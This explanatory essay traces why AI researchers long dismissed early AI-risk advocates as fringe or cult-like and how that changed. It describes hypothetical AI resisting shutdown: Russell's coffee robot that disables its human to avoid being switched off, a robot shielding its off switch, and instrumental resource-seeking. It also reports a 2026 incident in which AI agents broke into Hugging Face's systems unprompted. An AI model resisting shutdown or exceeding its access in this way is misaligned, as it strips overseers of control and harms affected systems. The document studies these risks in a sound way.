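# Why AI researchers dismissed early AI-risk advocates as a cult or fringe group, and how that reputation changed

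## Who were the early AI-risk advocates, and what did they claim?

AI-risk advocates argue publicly that advanced artificial intelligence could cause human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. From about 2000, the most visible advocates were a small group in the United States, mostly outside universities, centered on the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit he helped found. For more than a decade, many AI researchers ignored this group, and some who noticed it called it fringe or compared it to a cult. Many established researchers have since come to share at least part of the worry, but much of the derision of the original group remains.

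Mainstream AI researchers are people who publish at the main AI conferences or hold research posts at universities or AI companies. The term doesn't depend on their beliefs, so a mainstream researcher can also be an AI-risk advocate.

### Warnings from established scientists

The idea is older than the circle, and some of its first advocates had excellent credentials. In December 1959 Norbert Wiener, an MIT mathematics professor who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), lectured on it at a meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science. *Science* published the lecture the following May.

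In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) described an IBM checkers program that learned from its own games and, after 10 to 20 hours of play and training, could beat the person who had programmed it. Wiener reasoned that such a machine finds strategies its designer did not foresee, faster than the designer can follow. People can correct a machine only if they learn what it is doing before the damage is done, so its goal has to be right at the start. For example, a bottle factory programmed for maximum output could bankrupt its owner with unsalable bottles before the owner knew to stop it. Wiener wrote that anyone who starts a fast and irreversible process had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine" is the one they really desire.

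Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, traces today's thinking about existential risk (the risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects) back to Wiener's article, and reads Wiener as warning that capable machines may question human control and try to reverse it. One passage supports that reading. In it, Wiener compares the machine to a clever slave and doubts that it can be both fully intelligent and fully obedient. But most of the article is about how machines could do harm without rebelling, because they act fast and have been given a badly chosen goal. The advocates made a similar argument fifty years later.

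Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who had written the checkers program, replied to Wiener in the same journal in September 1960. "A machine is not a genie, it does not work by magic," he wrote, as quoted in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*. He argued that any intentions a machine seems to have are the programmer's own or follow from rules the programmer laid down. This does not refute much of Wiener's case, since a rule can have consequences its author never thought of, but Samuel did address the argument and did not treat Wiener as a crank. According to the newsletter Pessimists Archive, the warning also made headlines, and reporters took it seriously because it came from a pioneer. In the U.S. News & World Report interview *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, Wiener said there was "definitely" a danger that computers might someday get the upper hand, and he attributed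 it to intellectual laziness.

Later advocates relied most on an argument from I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) imagined a machine far better than any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, the machine could design a better one, which could design a better one again, leading to what Good called an "intelligence explosion". The first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Many quotations drop this condition, though Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* includes it.

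Good opened his 1965 paper by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. In a 1962 essay, he had proposed that there should eventually be only one of these "futuristic oracles", under the United Nations, so that rival machines would not come into conflict. By 1970 he was explaining why people could not rely on being able to switch such a machine off. It could recommend its own operators, suggest paying them well, pick older men with no fear of losing their jobs, and in time replace them with robots. Good wanted an association to study the problem and hoped for a thorough discussion of safeguards by 1980.

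Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Singularity Institute, included the 1970 passage in a timeline of early ideas in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012). The timeline also quotes Turing, who in 1951 expected machines at some stage "to take control". When a reader asked about its purpose, Muehlhauser replied that knowing the history could, among other things, "reduce unwarranted hero worship". Yudkowsky's followers therefore had good reason to know that he had not thought of all this himself.

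The question also came up occasionally inside the field. *Controlling Super-Intelligent Machines* (1991), published in the magazine of Canada's AI association, discussed how people might control a machine significantly more intelligent than any human. But no research program grew out of any of this. The philosopher David Chalmers, who took up the subject after an invitation to speak at a Singularity Institute conference, thought the neglect was a shame. In *The Singularity* (2010), he observed that although Good was an eminent academic, Good's 1965 article was little appreciated, and the discussion moved to internet forums, popular books and the institute's own workshops. Chalmers guessed that the idea's "highly speculative flavor" had put academics off.

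### From mailing lists to a movement

Transhumanists took up the idea on their forums. They hope to use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind, including aging. Their main meeting place in the 1990s was the extropians mailing list, which opened in 1991. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list*, a web post introducing a searchable archive, names several notable members, including the economist Robin Hanson, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the inventor Ray Kurzweil, Julian Assange (later of WikiLeaks) and Yudkowsky. It also names Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI as a field, so the list had some connection to the mainstream. Much of the discussion was about "the Singularity", a term that the novelist and computer science professor Vernor Vinge popularized in 1993 for the moment when machines surpass human intelligence and the future becomes impossible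 to predict.

Yudkowsky joined these discussions as a teenager. Before he focused on risk, he wanted the Singularity to come sooner, and in March 1999 he launched a restricted mailing list for people working toward it. Its description page, *LIST: Singularitarians*, gives the members' aim as bringing the Singularity about "as fast as possible".

The Singularity Institute grew out of that enthusiasm. Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, a wiki chronology, dates its founding to July 27, 2000, by Yudkowsky, then aged 20, and two supporters, Brian Atkins and Sabine Stoeckel. The institute's tax forms gave its mission as to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". Between 2000 and 2003, Yudkowsky stopped believing that a superintelligent machine would work out what was morally right and do it. The institute's purpose shifted more slowly, and by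 2010 its mission statement referred to improving "the probability of humanity surviving future technological advances". Timelines' *Timeline of AI safety* treats 2000 to 2012 as a single period, in which the first AI safety organizations appeared in close connection with transhumanism. AI safety is research on preventing harm from AI, in this history mostly from very capable future systems.

In 2005 the institute moved from Atlanta to the San Francisco Bay Area. The next year the investor Peter Thiel began to fund it, and it held the first of its annual Singularity Summits at Stanford University. In November 2006 Hanson, by then at George Mason University, started the blog Overcoming Bias, where Yudkowsky wrote almost daily on probability, cognitive bias, quantum mechanics, ethics and AI. These essays are known as the Sequences. Yudkowsky covered so many subjects because he believed that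 humanity might get only one attempt at superintelligent AI and would have to work out the right answer in advance, and that most people reason too badly to do so. He also needed staff, and as early as 2003 he had told a mailing list that he hoped to write a book on rationality to attract the "extremely bright programmers" the institute lacked.

In February 2009 Yudkowsky used the essays to seed a new group forum, LessWrong. It became the main meeting place of the rationalist community, the movement that formed around Overcoming Bias, LessWrong and later the blog Slate Star Codex. Most of the discussion there had nothing to do with AI, but the institute openly described the forum as "a key venue" for recruitment in its own account of its work in 2009, which Timelines quotes. In 2012 members of the same circle gave the name Center for Applied Rationality to a new organization that taught classes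 in reasoning skills. After selling its Summit, the Singularity Institute renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in January 2013 and turned from public outreach toward mathematical research.

By then the community overlapped with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good per unit of money or time. Both groups favored explicit calculation, and if AI could end humanity, work to prevent that seemed to do a great deal of good for the money. But in May 2012 Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell, a charity evaluator close to the movement, explained on LessWrong why GiveWell would not recommend the institute to donors. Effective altruists nevertheless became the main funders of AI safety.

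The movement worked mostly outside academia, and Oxford University was the main exception. Bostrom directed the Future of Humanity Institute there from 2005, and during that time he wrote *Superintelligence* (2014), which brought the argument to a much wider audience.

### The argument, step by step

*Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, 2010), a short paper from the institute, sets out most of the argument, and Chalmers's article of the same year states the first two steps more carefully. Before 2014 the argument ran roughly as follows.

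1. **Human-level AI is possible.** Chalmers's main support is that the brain is a machine and that people will in time be able to emulate it closely enough to reproduce its behavior. Yudkowsky and colleagues gave no date. They granted that researchers had underestimated the difficulty before, and said only that nobody could rule out success within decades.
2. **Such an AI may improve itself, perhaps quickly.** This is Good's reasoning with a brake added. Each improvement makes the AI better at finding the next one, but the easy improvements go first. The institute expected the first effect to win, partly because there might by then be a glut of cheap hardware on which to run many fast copies, and partly because humans are probably nowhere near the ceiling of intelligence.
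3. **Almost any goal gives reasons to seek resources and to avoid shutdown.** Whatever a system is trying to achieve, more energy and material will usually help, and a system that someone has switched off achieves nothing. The danger is therefore indifference, with no need for malice: people depend on resources that the AI could put to other uses. For the same reason a badly designed AI might behave well until it was too powerful to stop.
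4. **Specifying good goals is hard.** Human values are complicated, and people cannot read them off by looking inward. Nor would a fixed list do, since an AI that held to the moral code of 1800 might now be fighting to restore slavery. Mistakes would also tend to last. A man who does not want to kill will refuse a pill that would make him want to, and an AI would in the same way tend to protect whatever goals it already had, good or bad.

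The institute concluded from these steps that a broad range of AI designs could look safe at first and still lead to human extinction. It also concluded that someone should learn to build "Friendly AI", with benevolent goals that survive self-modification, before anyone built AI without such goals.

Each step can be disputed separately, and people inside the circle did dispute them. Hanson expected very capable machines but thought the change would come gradually and across the whole economy. He and Yudkowsky debated this on Overcoming Bias in late 2008. Chalmers pointed out that the second step assumes intelligence is a single thing that can be measured and compared between systems.

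A cruder version of the argument did not help the advocates' reputation. In 1996 Yudkowsky, aged 17, argued from the speed of computer chips. He assumed that speed doubles with every two years of design work, and that human-level AIs take over the designing. The first doubling takes two years. The designers then run twice as fast, so the next takes one year, the next six months, and so on. The sum 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … comes to 4, so infinitely many doublings would occur within four years. Chalmers noted that this is physically impossible, though speeds far beyond the human may be possible. Yudkowsky's date for the Singularity was 2021. Good had predicted an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, and Vinge had given a window from 2005 to 2030. Yudkowsky later marked the essay obsolete and dropped both the date and the reasoning from hardware, and the 2010 paper treats AI as mainly a software problem.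 Chalmers preferred to speak of centuries, though he thought human-level AI was more likely than not before 2100. Outsiders tend to remember the dates, although none of the argument's four steps needs one.

### Wrong, fringe, cult

Critics said the advocates were wrong, were a fringe group and were a cult, often making all three accusations together. A fringe group is one whose work a scientific field does not accept as competent, whether or not its claims are true. In popular use, "cult" is both an insult and a description of a group that has a revered leader, exerts strong control over its members and is hard to leave.

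Calling the advocates wrong, fringe or a cult makes three very different charges, as some invented cases show. A professor thinks the advocates are wrong because self-improving software would soon stall, with each improvement harder to find than the last. A conference reviewer treats an author as fringe, rejecting a manuscript after one look at a biography that lists no degree and no working system. A woman describes a cult when she reports that her brother gave the group his savings on its leader's advice and lost every friend he had when he began to doubt.

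Testing the professor's claim would require studying AI systems and how research progresses. The reviewer's judgment depends on training and publication records, and the sister's on how the group treats its members. Proving one of these claims would not settle the others. Wiener was an eminent scientist, and Samuel still thought he was mistaken. A commune that worships its founder could be right about an approaching asteroid that a well-run university department had missed.

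The separation has a limit, because someone who cannot judge the argument has to rely partly on who is making it, and credentials are then a reasonable, if weak, guide. Cult-like pressure would matter in a similar way. If a thousand people believe something because one man does, their agreement adds little evidence beyond his own belief. That is a reason to give less weight to the number of believers, but it does not affect the four steps, which a reader can check without trusting anybody.

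## What reasons did AI researchers give for dismissing them?

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), one of the field's main scientific societies, came closest to giving an official answer. In 2008 its president, the Microsoft researcher Eric Horvitz, commissioned a panel on the long-term future of AI and asked it to consider fears about losing control of intelligent machines. Over the following years, individual researchers gave their own reasons, mostly in interviews and online arguments. Four came up repeatedly: human-level AI is too far off to worry about, being intelligent doesn't make a machine want to dominate, engineers will make AI safe as they build it, and talk of doom drives people to despair.

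### The 2008–2009 panel

Horvitz chaired the panel with Bart Selman of Cornell University. AAAI lists 25 members, including eminent researchers such as Tom Mitchell, Barbara Grosz, Sebastian Thrun and Margaret Boden. Andrew Ng and Oren Etzioni, who later became two of the best-known skeptics, were also members. Nobody from the Singularity Institute was on the panel, but its terms of reference cited the advocates' central idea, referring to both Good's "intelligence explosion" and Vinge's writing on the Singularity.

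The members talked by email and phone for several months and then met in February 2009 at Asilomar, a conference center on the California coast. They worked in three subgroups. David McAllester, a machine-learning researcher in Chicago, chaired the subgroup on the pace of progress and concerns about control. Milind Tambe's group studied shorter-term challenges such as privacy, criminal uses of AI, and machines that can explain their reasoning. David Waltz's group covered law and ethics, including who should pay when an autonomous system causes costly, unforeseen damage.

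In their interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, Horvitz and Selman (2009) summed up the panel members' view as "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and any large-scale loss of control. The panel's control subgroup suggested telling the public about "the low likelihood of the radical outcomes" and sharing "the rationale for the overall comfort of scientists in this realm".

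The interim report doesn't contain that rationale, and its closest remark is about the speed of progress. Biologists met at Asilomar in 1975, during a moratorium on some gene-splicing research, because their field was moving alarmingly fast. Horvitz and Selman wrote that AI, by contrast, had made "relatively graceful, ongoing progress", and that its scientists found the pace somewhat disappointing. Slow progress is a reason to think that a danger is far off, but it is little evidence of how bad the danger would be.

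Horvitz and Selman attributed the worry to lay people, futurists and science-fiction writers. They named Ray Kurzweil and Isaac Asimov, but not Good or Wiener. The interim report doesn't call anybody a cult, but Horvitz, who headed the field's scientific society, went further in an interview for The New York Times' *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009). "Technologists are replacing religion," he said, and he compared their ideas to the Rapture, the belief of some Christians that God will carry the faithful up to heaven at the end of the world.

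Dismissing a concern because of where it came from is a weak argument if the skeptics are wrong about its origins. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the field's standard textbook, gave the fullest reply to the skeptics. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019), he discussed a similar charge by Etzioni, who had likened Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking to weavers throwing their shoes into the looms. Russell pointed out that Turing, Wiener, Good and Minsky had all raised concerns, and that nobody could call them unqualified to discuss AI.

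The panel was also less dismissive than its headline. Its members agreed that it would be valuable to do more research on how to predict and check what complex computer systems might do, so that fewer of the results would come as a surprise. This fairly describes much of what people now call AI safety. Some members wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion" and technical work on how likely one was. Horvitz told a radio interviewer that he had "mixed feelings", although he thought that expecting one of his virtual receptionists to lead to a machine that takes over the world was like expecting a kite to evolve into a 747.

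The clearest dissent came from McAllester, the chair of the control subgroup. When an outsider later emailed him to ask whether the panel had made progress in sharing its rationale, he replied that many people had supported the wording, but that he personally thought an "AI chain reaction" in the next few decades "should not be dismissed". He meant much the same thing as Good's intelligence explosion, and added that he was trying his very hardest to make it happen. *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, a 2015 Slate Star Codex post listing prominent researchers who took the subject seriously, quotes a newspaper report in which McAllester called the prospect "incredibly dangerous". It also quotes his blog, where he complained that most computer science academics "dismiss any talk of real success in artificial intelligence".

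A 2012 book reprinted the interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, with a note that the final report had still not appeared. In a commentary on the reprint, the AI researcher Itamar Arel read the report as expressing the field's disappointment at the lack of a breakthrough. Arel thought a breakthrough might still come fairly soon, and that simply dismissing such scenarios could prove "a historical mistake of epic proportions".

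### Too far away to work on

Andrew Ng gave the best-known version of this objection in February 2015, when he was chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu. In Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, Ng said he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on "combating overpopulation on the planet Mars". Mars might well be overcrowded and polluted hundreds of years from now, he said, but nobody can do anything productive about it today. In his view, AI might likewise turn evil in hundreds or thousands of years.

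Ng had some evidence for this. Translation programs had by then processed nearly all parallel English and Chinese text, far more than anyone could read in a lifetime, and still translated much worse than people. He inferred that people must learn in a very different way, and that human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms.

Ng used the line for years. In *Chief Scientist at Baidu, Andrew Ng, Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat*, he added that "we haven't even landed on the planet yet!" At a conference covered by Fortune (2016), he said that he didn't object to people starting committees on the subject but did not want to be on one, though he had been on AAAI's. In an article from the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2017), he argued that hype about evil AI was distracting people from a much more serious problem, the loss of jobs.

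Russell answered that when to start on a problem depends on both when it will arrive and how long the solution will take. If astronomers found a large asteroid due to hit Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start working on a solution. He also thought the analogy was bad, because nobody is moving billions of people to Mars, whereas the world is putting huge resources into making AI more capable. A better comparison would be a plan to move humanity to Mars without considering what people would breathe there.

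*AI Researchers On AI Risk* also quotes a historical example from Russell. The physicist Ernest Rutherford declared that extracting atomic energy would never be feasible, and less than 24 hours later Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Experts can be confident that something is remote and still be wrong, though one example doesn't show how often they are right.

These replies answer Ng's point about dates better than his claim that early work would be unproductive. Astronomers know what an asteroid is, while in 2015 nobody knew what a human-level AI would look like inside. Even McAllester (2024), in *AI Safety*, the slides for a university course, asked whether safety issues were premature and conceded that "discussions of future safety need to make assumptions about future architectures". Still, not all useful work depends on the architecture. AAAI's skeptical panel had itself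 asked for better ways to verify what complex systems will do.

A few skeptics seemed to think superhuman AI was impossible, not just remote. Horvitz traces the *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, a long-running project to assess AI's effects on society, back to the AAAI panel. The project's first major report, in 2016, stated that "there is no race of superhuman robots on the horizon or probably even possible". Russell took this to mean that superhuman AI is impossible, and compared it to leading cancer biologists announcing they had always known there would never be a cure. He found no argument for the claim in the report and suspected "tribalism", an instinct to defend the field against a perceived attack. His reading is a little uncharitable, since a "race of superhuman robots" is more specific than superhuman AI, but the report gave no support for the claim.

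AI's progress since then has greatly weakened the premise that human-level AI is centuries away. By 2023 Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta and the most prominent skeptic, had admitted in TIME's *Yann LeCun* that the performance of large language models had surprised people in the field, including him. In October 2026, according to the Korean news report *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"* (Park, 2026), he told an audience in Seoul that today's AI only replays knowledge people have already accumulated, except in mathematics and software development. These exceptions are very important because Good's argument starts from a machine that is skilled at designing machines, and designing AI consists largely of mathematics and software.

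LeCun still makes a narrower claim, that the present kind of AI won't reach human-level intelligence. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he regards language models as a dead end and left Meta to build "world models", which are meant to learn how physical surroundings behave and predict what happens next. Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning at Berkeley, still calls superintelligence a science-fiction term in *Michael I. Jordan on AI* (Cerf, 2026). In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) grants that AI poses many real risks but rejects the idea that it will wipe out humanity by 2030. Marcus may be right, but doubting that deadline is very different from dismissing the danger as being as remote as overcrowding on Mars.

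### No drive to dominate

LeCun's main objection was that people overestimate the danger because they confuse intelligence with the drive to achieve dominance. He and the neuroscientist Tony Zador argued in a 2019 article for Scientific American that intelligence doesn't produce that drive "any more than horns do", and that humans evolved it because they are social animals that live in hierarchies. LeCun's favorite counterexample, which he also gave to TIME, is the orangutan, a clever and mostly solitary animal with no wish to dominate others.

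When LeCun posted the article on Facebook, Russell replied in the comments and Yoshua Bengio more or less refereed. Bengio had shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* preserves the exchange. "Instrumental convergence" refers to the third step of the advocates' argument, about seeking resources and avoiding shutdown.

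Russell replied with a small mathematical model. A robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee, and nobody has given it hatred, ambition or a survival instinct. A human might switch it off on the way, and the robot has a button that would switch off the human. The reward is 1 and the probability of shutdown is *p*. The robot's expected reward is 1 − *p* if it leaves the human alone and 1 if it presses the button first, so it presses the button whenever *p* is above zero.

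LeCun said that he understood the argument, and that it was relevant only in a fantasy world where people were clever enough to build superintelligent machines and "ridiculously stupid" enough to give them moronic objectives without safeguards. In terms of the model, he would add a penalty *c* for harming the human. Pressing the button then yields 1 − *c*, and the robot leaves the human alone as long as *c* is larger than *p*. He also argued that the robot has no reason to protect itself once it has delivered the coffee, that designers can add new terms to the objective when something goes wrong, and that a second machine built only to stop the first would beat it, given similar computing power. Zador added that killing people is risky for any robot that isn't omnipotent, because people fight back.

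The penalty only covers harms that somebody has thought of. Zador suggested that a sufficiently powerful robot could put a force field around its off switch and leave people unharmed. The robot would incur no penalty for hurting anyone, but its owners could no longer turn it off, which Russell said he was trying to prevent too. He also used a real example from Facebook, LeCun's employer. LeCun had mentioned that the company stopped maximizing clicks some years earlier, and Russell asked why. Facebook had given the wrong objective to a system that reached billions of people.

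LeCun began by saying that machines wouldn't want to protect themselves unless people built that desire in, and ended by saying that people would build in something to prevent it. Russell won the first point, but a proof about a toy robot can't show how strong such tendencies will be in real systems. LeCun thought such derived goals would be much weaker than built-in ones. The orangutan example doesn't help him much, though, because people have cleared a great deal of orangutan forest without any desire to dominate orangutans.

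Another version of the objection comes from the psychologist Steven Pinker, whom McAllester quotes in his slides. Pinker finds it absurd that an AI could be superintelligent yet wreak havoc because of elementary misunderstandings about what people want. The roboticist Rodney Brooks similarly argued that a program clever enough to subvert human society would understand the problems it was causing. Russell agreed that it might well understand them, but that understanding gives it no reason to stop if the problems don't count in its objective.

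Recent progress has helped both sides of this dispute. Language models interpret ordinary instructions well, so people can now state goals in plain English. This makes Pinker's point look stronger than it did when the advocates imagined programmers having to specify human values. But McAllester's other reassurance has quickly become outdated. In 2024 he described the leading models as servants that carried out one instruction and waited for the next, with no persistent goals of their own, but he also predicted that people would inevitably build AIs with such goals.

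In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without anyone directing the attack. LeCun said the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). He meant this as reassurance, but it is very close to what Russell and Wiener had warned about, a machine that does harm by pursuing the task it was given. The break-in shows that the absence of a wish to dominate is not much protection by itself, though it doesn't show that AI systems will fight to stay switched on, let alone kill anybody.

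### Engineers will make it safe

Many researchers have assumed that people will get the necessary safeguards right in time. Alon Halevy, a computer scientist at the University of Washington and an editor of the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*, gave an early version of this view, arguing that making a system reasonably intelligent is so hard that making it friendly will be "relatively easy".

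At a press event in Paris, LeCun compared asking how to make superintelligent AI safe to asking in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe (Taylor 2023, *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*). Turbojets did not exist yet, and engineers later made them extremely reliable. He said there was "no question" that machines would eventually outsmart people, but that people could still switch off the data center running such a machine, or decide not to build a design that looked unsafe. He told TIME that he would hard-wire guardrails into AI systems so that no output could violate them, and that designing the guardrails would be somewhat like writing laws for people.

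This is a serious argument, and it matches how most technology has become safe. But TIME's editors added a note to the interview saying that the trial and error behind modern aviation safety had killed thousands of passengers. Engineers could learn from those crashes because each one killed only the people involved. In 1960, Wiener warned about machines that act too fast for anyone to correct them. A failure that ends human control would leave nobody able to correct the next design.

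Russell also replied that the off switch won't help against a superintelligent machine, because the machine will have thought of it too. He compared relying on the switch to trying to beat AlphaGo, the champion Go-playing program, "just by putting stones on the right squares". Pinker trusted the "culture of safety" in advanced societies, but Russell replied that such a culture consists of people pointing out how things might fail, so it makes little sense to cite it as a reason for them to keep quiet.

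Much of the disagreement is about speed. LeCun expects AI to advance gradually in many separate fields, and said in Seoul that a superhuman AI could not suddenly appear and rule over people. If he is right, early failures will be small and people can learn from them. The Singularity Institute expected that a system could improve itself quickly, which might leave no small failures to learn from. Progress up to late 2026 has been very fast, but people could test and use each model before the next one arrived. So far that fits LeCun's view better than a sudden leap, though it doesn't settle what happens when AI does most of the work of improving AI.

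The two sides also disagree about how much risk is acceptable. Bengio suggested in the 2019 debate that LeCun and Zador would be satisfied with a 99.9% probability of solving the problem, but Russell would not. With about eight billion people alive, a 0.1% chance of killing everyone means eight million expected deaths, not counting future generations. Bengio thought it reasonable to hope for a solution but wanted more research.

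LeCun's confidence in the engineers has held up worst, as his own later comments show. In 2019 he said that someone would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to build a powerful machine without safeguards. In 2026 he told Forlini that he had "zero concerns" about the recent incidents with rogue agents, because they were "totally preventable". He blamed isolation systems that were "leaky and horribly designed", and said that many AI labs lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity. Jordan gave the same explanation in Cerf's interview, and said that chemical engineers would never have let explosions happen just to see how bad they could get.

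Both men may be entirely right about the cause, but the advocates fear accidents that people could prevent and don't. It is also hard to argue that competent engineers will take care of safety while holding that the engineers in charge are incompetent. The objection now depends on a prediction that the labs will learn from small accidents before they can have a large one.

### Doom makes people despair

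The last objection is that the warnings themselves do harm. In The Decoder's *AI doomsayers are creating a cult of despair, two leading researchers warn*, LeCun describes those who preach AI doom as "apocalyptic cults" and complains that their prophecies leave most people feeling powerless. He argues that fear can be useful when it drives people to look for solutions, but that these pessimists "just get depressed and give up, awaiting their fate", while a small number of radicals with rich and terrified donors press governments for drastic measures.

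François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, called doomers (a usually mocking name for people who think AI is likely to cause catastrophe) and Singularity enthusiasts "eschatological cults", meaning cults built around the end of the world. He had heard from people so sure that AI would kill them within 10 to 20 years that they had stopped saving for retirement. Others had stopped because they expected AI to bring paradise by then.

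LeCun was reacting to posts copied from the chat server of PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to AI development. One member wrote of "months of grief", and another had trouble sleeping, eating and concentrating. The distress seems real, but a handful of messages from a forum for worried people can't show how common it is. In May 2026 LeCun said a small proportion of high school students were depressed after reading that AI would take their jobs and cause human extinction. Angelo (2026), in *An AI ‘godfather’ says CEOs hyping job loss are ‘extremely destructive’*, noted that no research was available on how even the warnings about jobs affect such students. The evidence about people who build AI is somewhat better. Forlini cites a Financial Times report that some staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK's AI Security Institute had sought counseling or taken time off because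 they feared their work could cause serious harm.

Whether the warnings frighten people has no bearing on whether they are true, and LeCun accepts that a risk deserves attention even if it scares people. The objection is more reasonable as advice on how to talk about the risk, since people who have given up won't help reduce it. But it applies only to those who say that catastrophe is certain. The Singularity Institute based its program on the assumption that people could still prevent one, and Russell wrote that the risks are "neither minimal nor insuperable". Progress in AI has done little to strengthen or weaken this objection, except that more people now have a reason to be frightened.

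LeCun and Chollet also used "cult" more narrowly than the word suggests. They were describing what the doomers believe and how it affects their lives, and did not claim that a leader controls the members or that leaving is hard. But LeCun has kept attacking the people as well as the argument. In the 2026 interview with Forlini, he called effective altruism "super toxic" and "a complete disaster", and said that its adherents in AI labs suffer from "paranoia" that leads to poor decisions. He also called Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, "completely deluded". Amodei denies being an effective altruist, and the old complaint that AI-risk advocates have never built anything does not apply to him, because he runs a leading AI company.

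## What besides the arguments made researchers dismissive?

Few AI researchers published a reason for dismissing the advocates, because most just ignored them. The field's history and professional habits probably explain some of the dismissal, but the evidence is much stronger for some causes than for others.

### The AI winters

An AI winter is a period when funding for AI and interest in it collapse after researchers have promised too much. The term comes from a panel at AAAI's 1984 meeting, where Roger Schank and other leading researchers warned that business enthusiasm was out of control. They feared a chain reaction like a nuclear winter, in which pessimism would spread from researchers to the press, funders would cut budgets, and serious research would end.

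By then the field had a long record of broken promises. Many of those who attended its founding workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956 expected human-level machines within a generation. One source of this optimism, according to a history quoted by the foundation Open Philanthropy (2016), was early researchers' belief that anyone who understood great chess playing would understand the core of human thought. In 1966 a US government committee found machine translation slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation, and funding stopped after about $20 million had been spent. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reported to Britain's Science Research Council that no part of the field had produced the major impact its researchers had promised, and the government ended support for AI at most British universities. The roboticist Hans Moravec blamed his colleagues' "web of increasing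 exaggeration", saying they felt unable to promise less in a new grant proposal than they had in the last one, so they promised more.

The historian Thomas Haigh thinks the AI winter of the 1970s is largely a myth. In *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, published in Communications of the ACM, he argues that the research community grew steadily throughout the decade, with membership of its main special interest group rising from 1,241 in 1973 to about 3,500 in 1978. According to TWiT, a podcast network that interviewed him, he thinks the story came mainly from a few elite laboratories that had lost easy government money. Haigh does accept a later winter. In another article for the same publication, he describes a government-funded bubble in the 1980s around expert systems, programs that imitate a specialist's decisions. When it burst, a two-decade slump followed.

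The Singularity Institute opened in 2000, in the middle of that slump. Many researchers had stopped calling their work AI and used names such as "machine learning" or "informatics", partly because the term "AI" put funders off. In 2005 John Markoff of The New York Times wrote that some had avoided the term for fear of looking like "wild-eyed dreamers". Outsiders who announced that superintelligence was coming embarrassed these researchers.

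Researchers had good reason to be cautious about AI predictions. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) studied five famous ones, including Dartmouth's and one of Kurzweil's, and found that experts were generally overconfident. But researchers could also be too skeptical. Frank Rosenblatt, who invented an early neural network called the perceptron, predicted that such machines might eventually learn, make decisions and translate languages. After Minsky and Seymour Papert published a critical book in 1969, neural network projects struggled to get funding for more than a decade. Neural networks now do everything Rosenblatt predicted.

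There is good evidence that the later slump happened and that researchers avoided calling their work AI. The claim that this made them dismiss warnings about AI is mostly inference. McAllester's complaint that his colleagues dismissed any talk of real success in AI supports this claim. But McAllester had worked through the same slump and took the danger seriously, and Ng and LeCun made their best-known dismissals after 2012, when the field was attracting heavy investment.

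### "Artificial general intelligence"

Researchers who still wanted to build human-level machines needed a new name for their goal. In about 2002, the AI entrepreneur Ben Goertzel was editing a book on the subject. He later recalled that its working title was "Real AI", which he knew was too controversial, so he asked his friends for alternatives. Shane Legg, who had once worked for him, suggested "artificial general intelligence", or AGI. According to IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?*, the book popularized the term in 2007, and Goertzel contrasted AGI with "narrow AI", which can handle only particular tasks. The new name was more polite than "Real AI", but it still implied that nearly everyone else in the field was working on narrow AI.

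Legg went on to co-found the AI company DeepMind in 2010. In Heaven's *Artificial general intelligence* (2020), he said that talking about AGI in the early 2000s put a person on the "lunatic fringe", and that people at conferences were still rolling their eyes when DeepMind started. Heaven still called AGI the field's most divisive idea in 2020.

The term "AGI" also had awkward associations. Goertzel founded the AGI conference series and had been the Singularity Institute's director of research. Muehlhauser and Goertzel (2012) began *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* by listing what they agreed on, including that technology could prevent involuntary death and that people could enhance themselves by merging with machines. The two men also had large disagreements, but a skeptical professor who looked up AGI would have come across these transhumanist ideas first.

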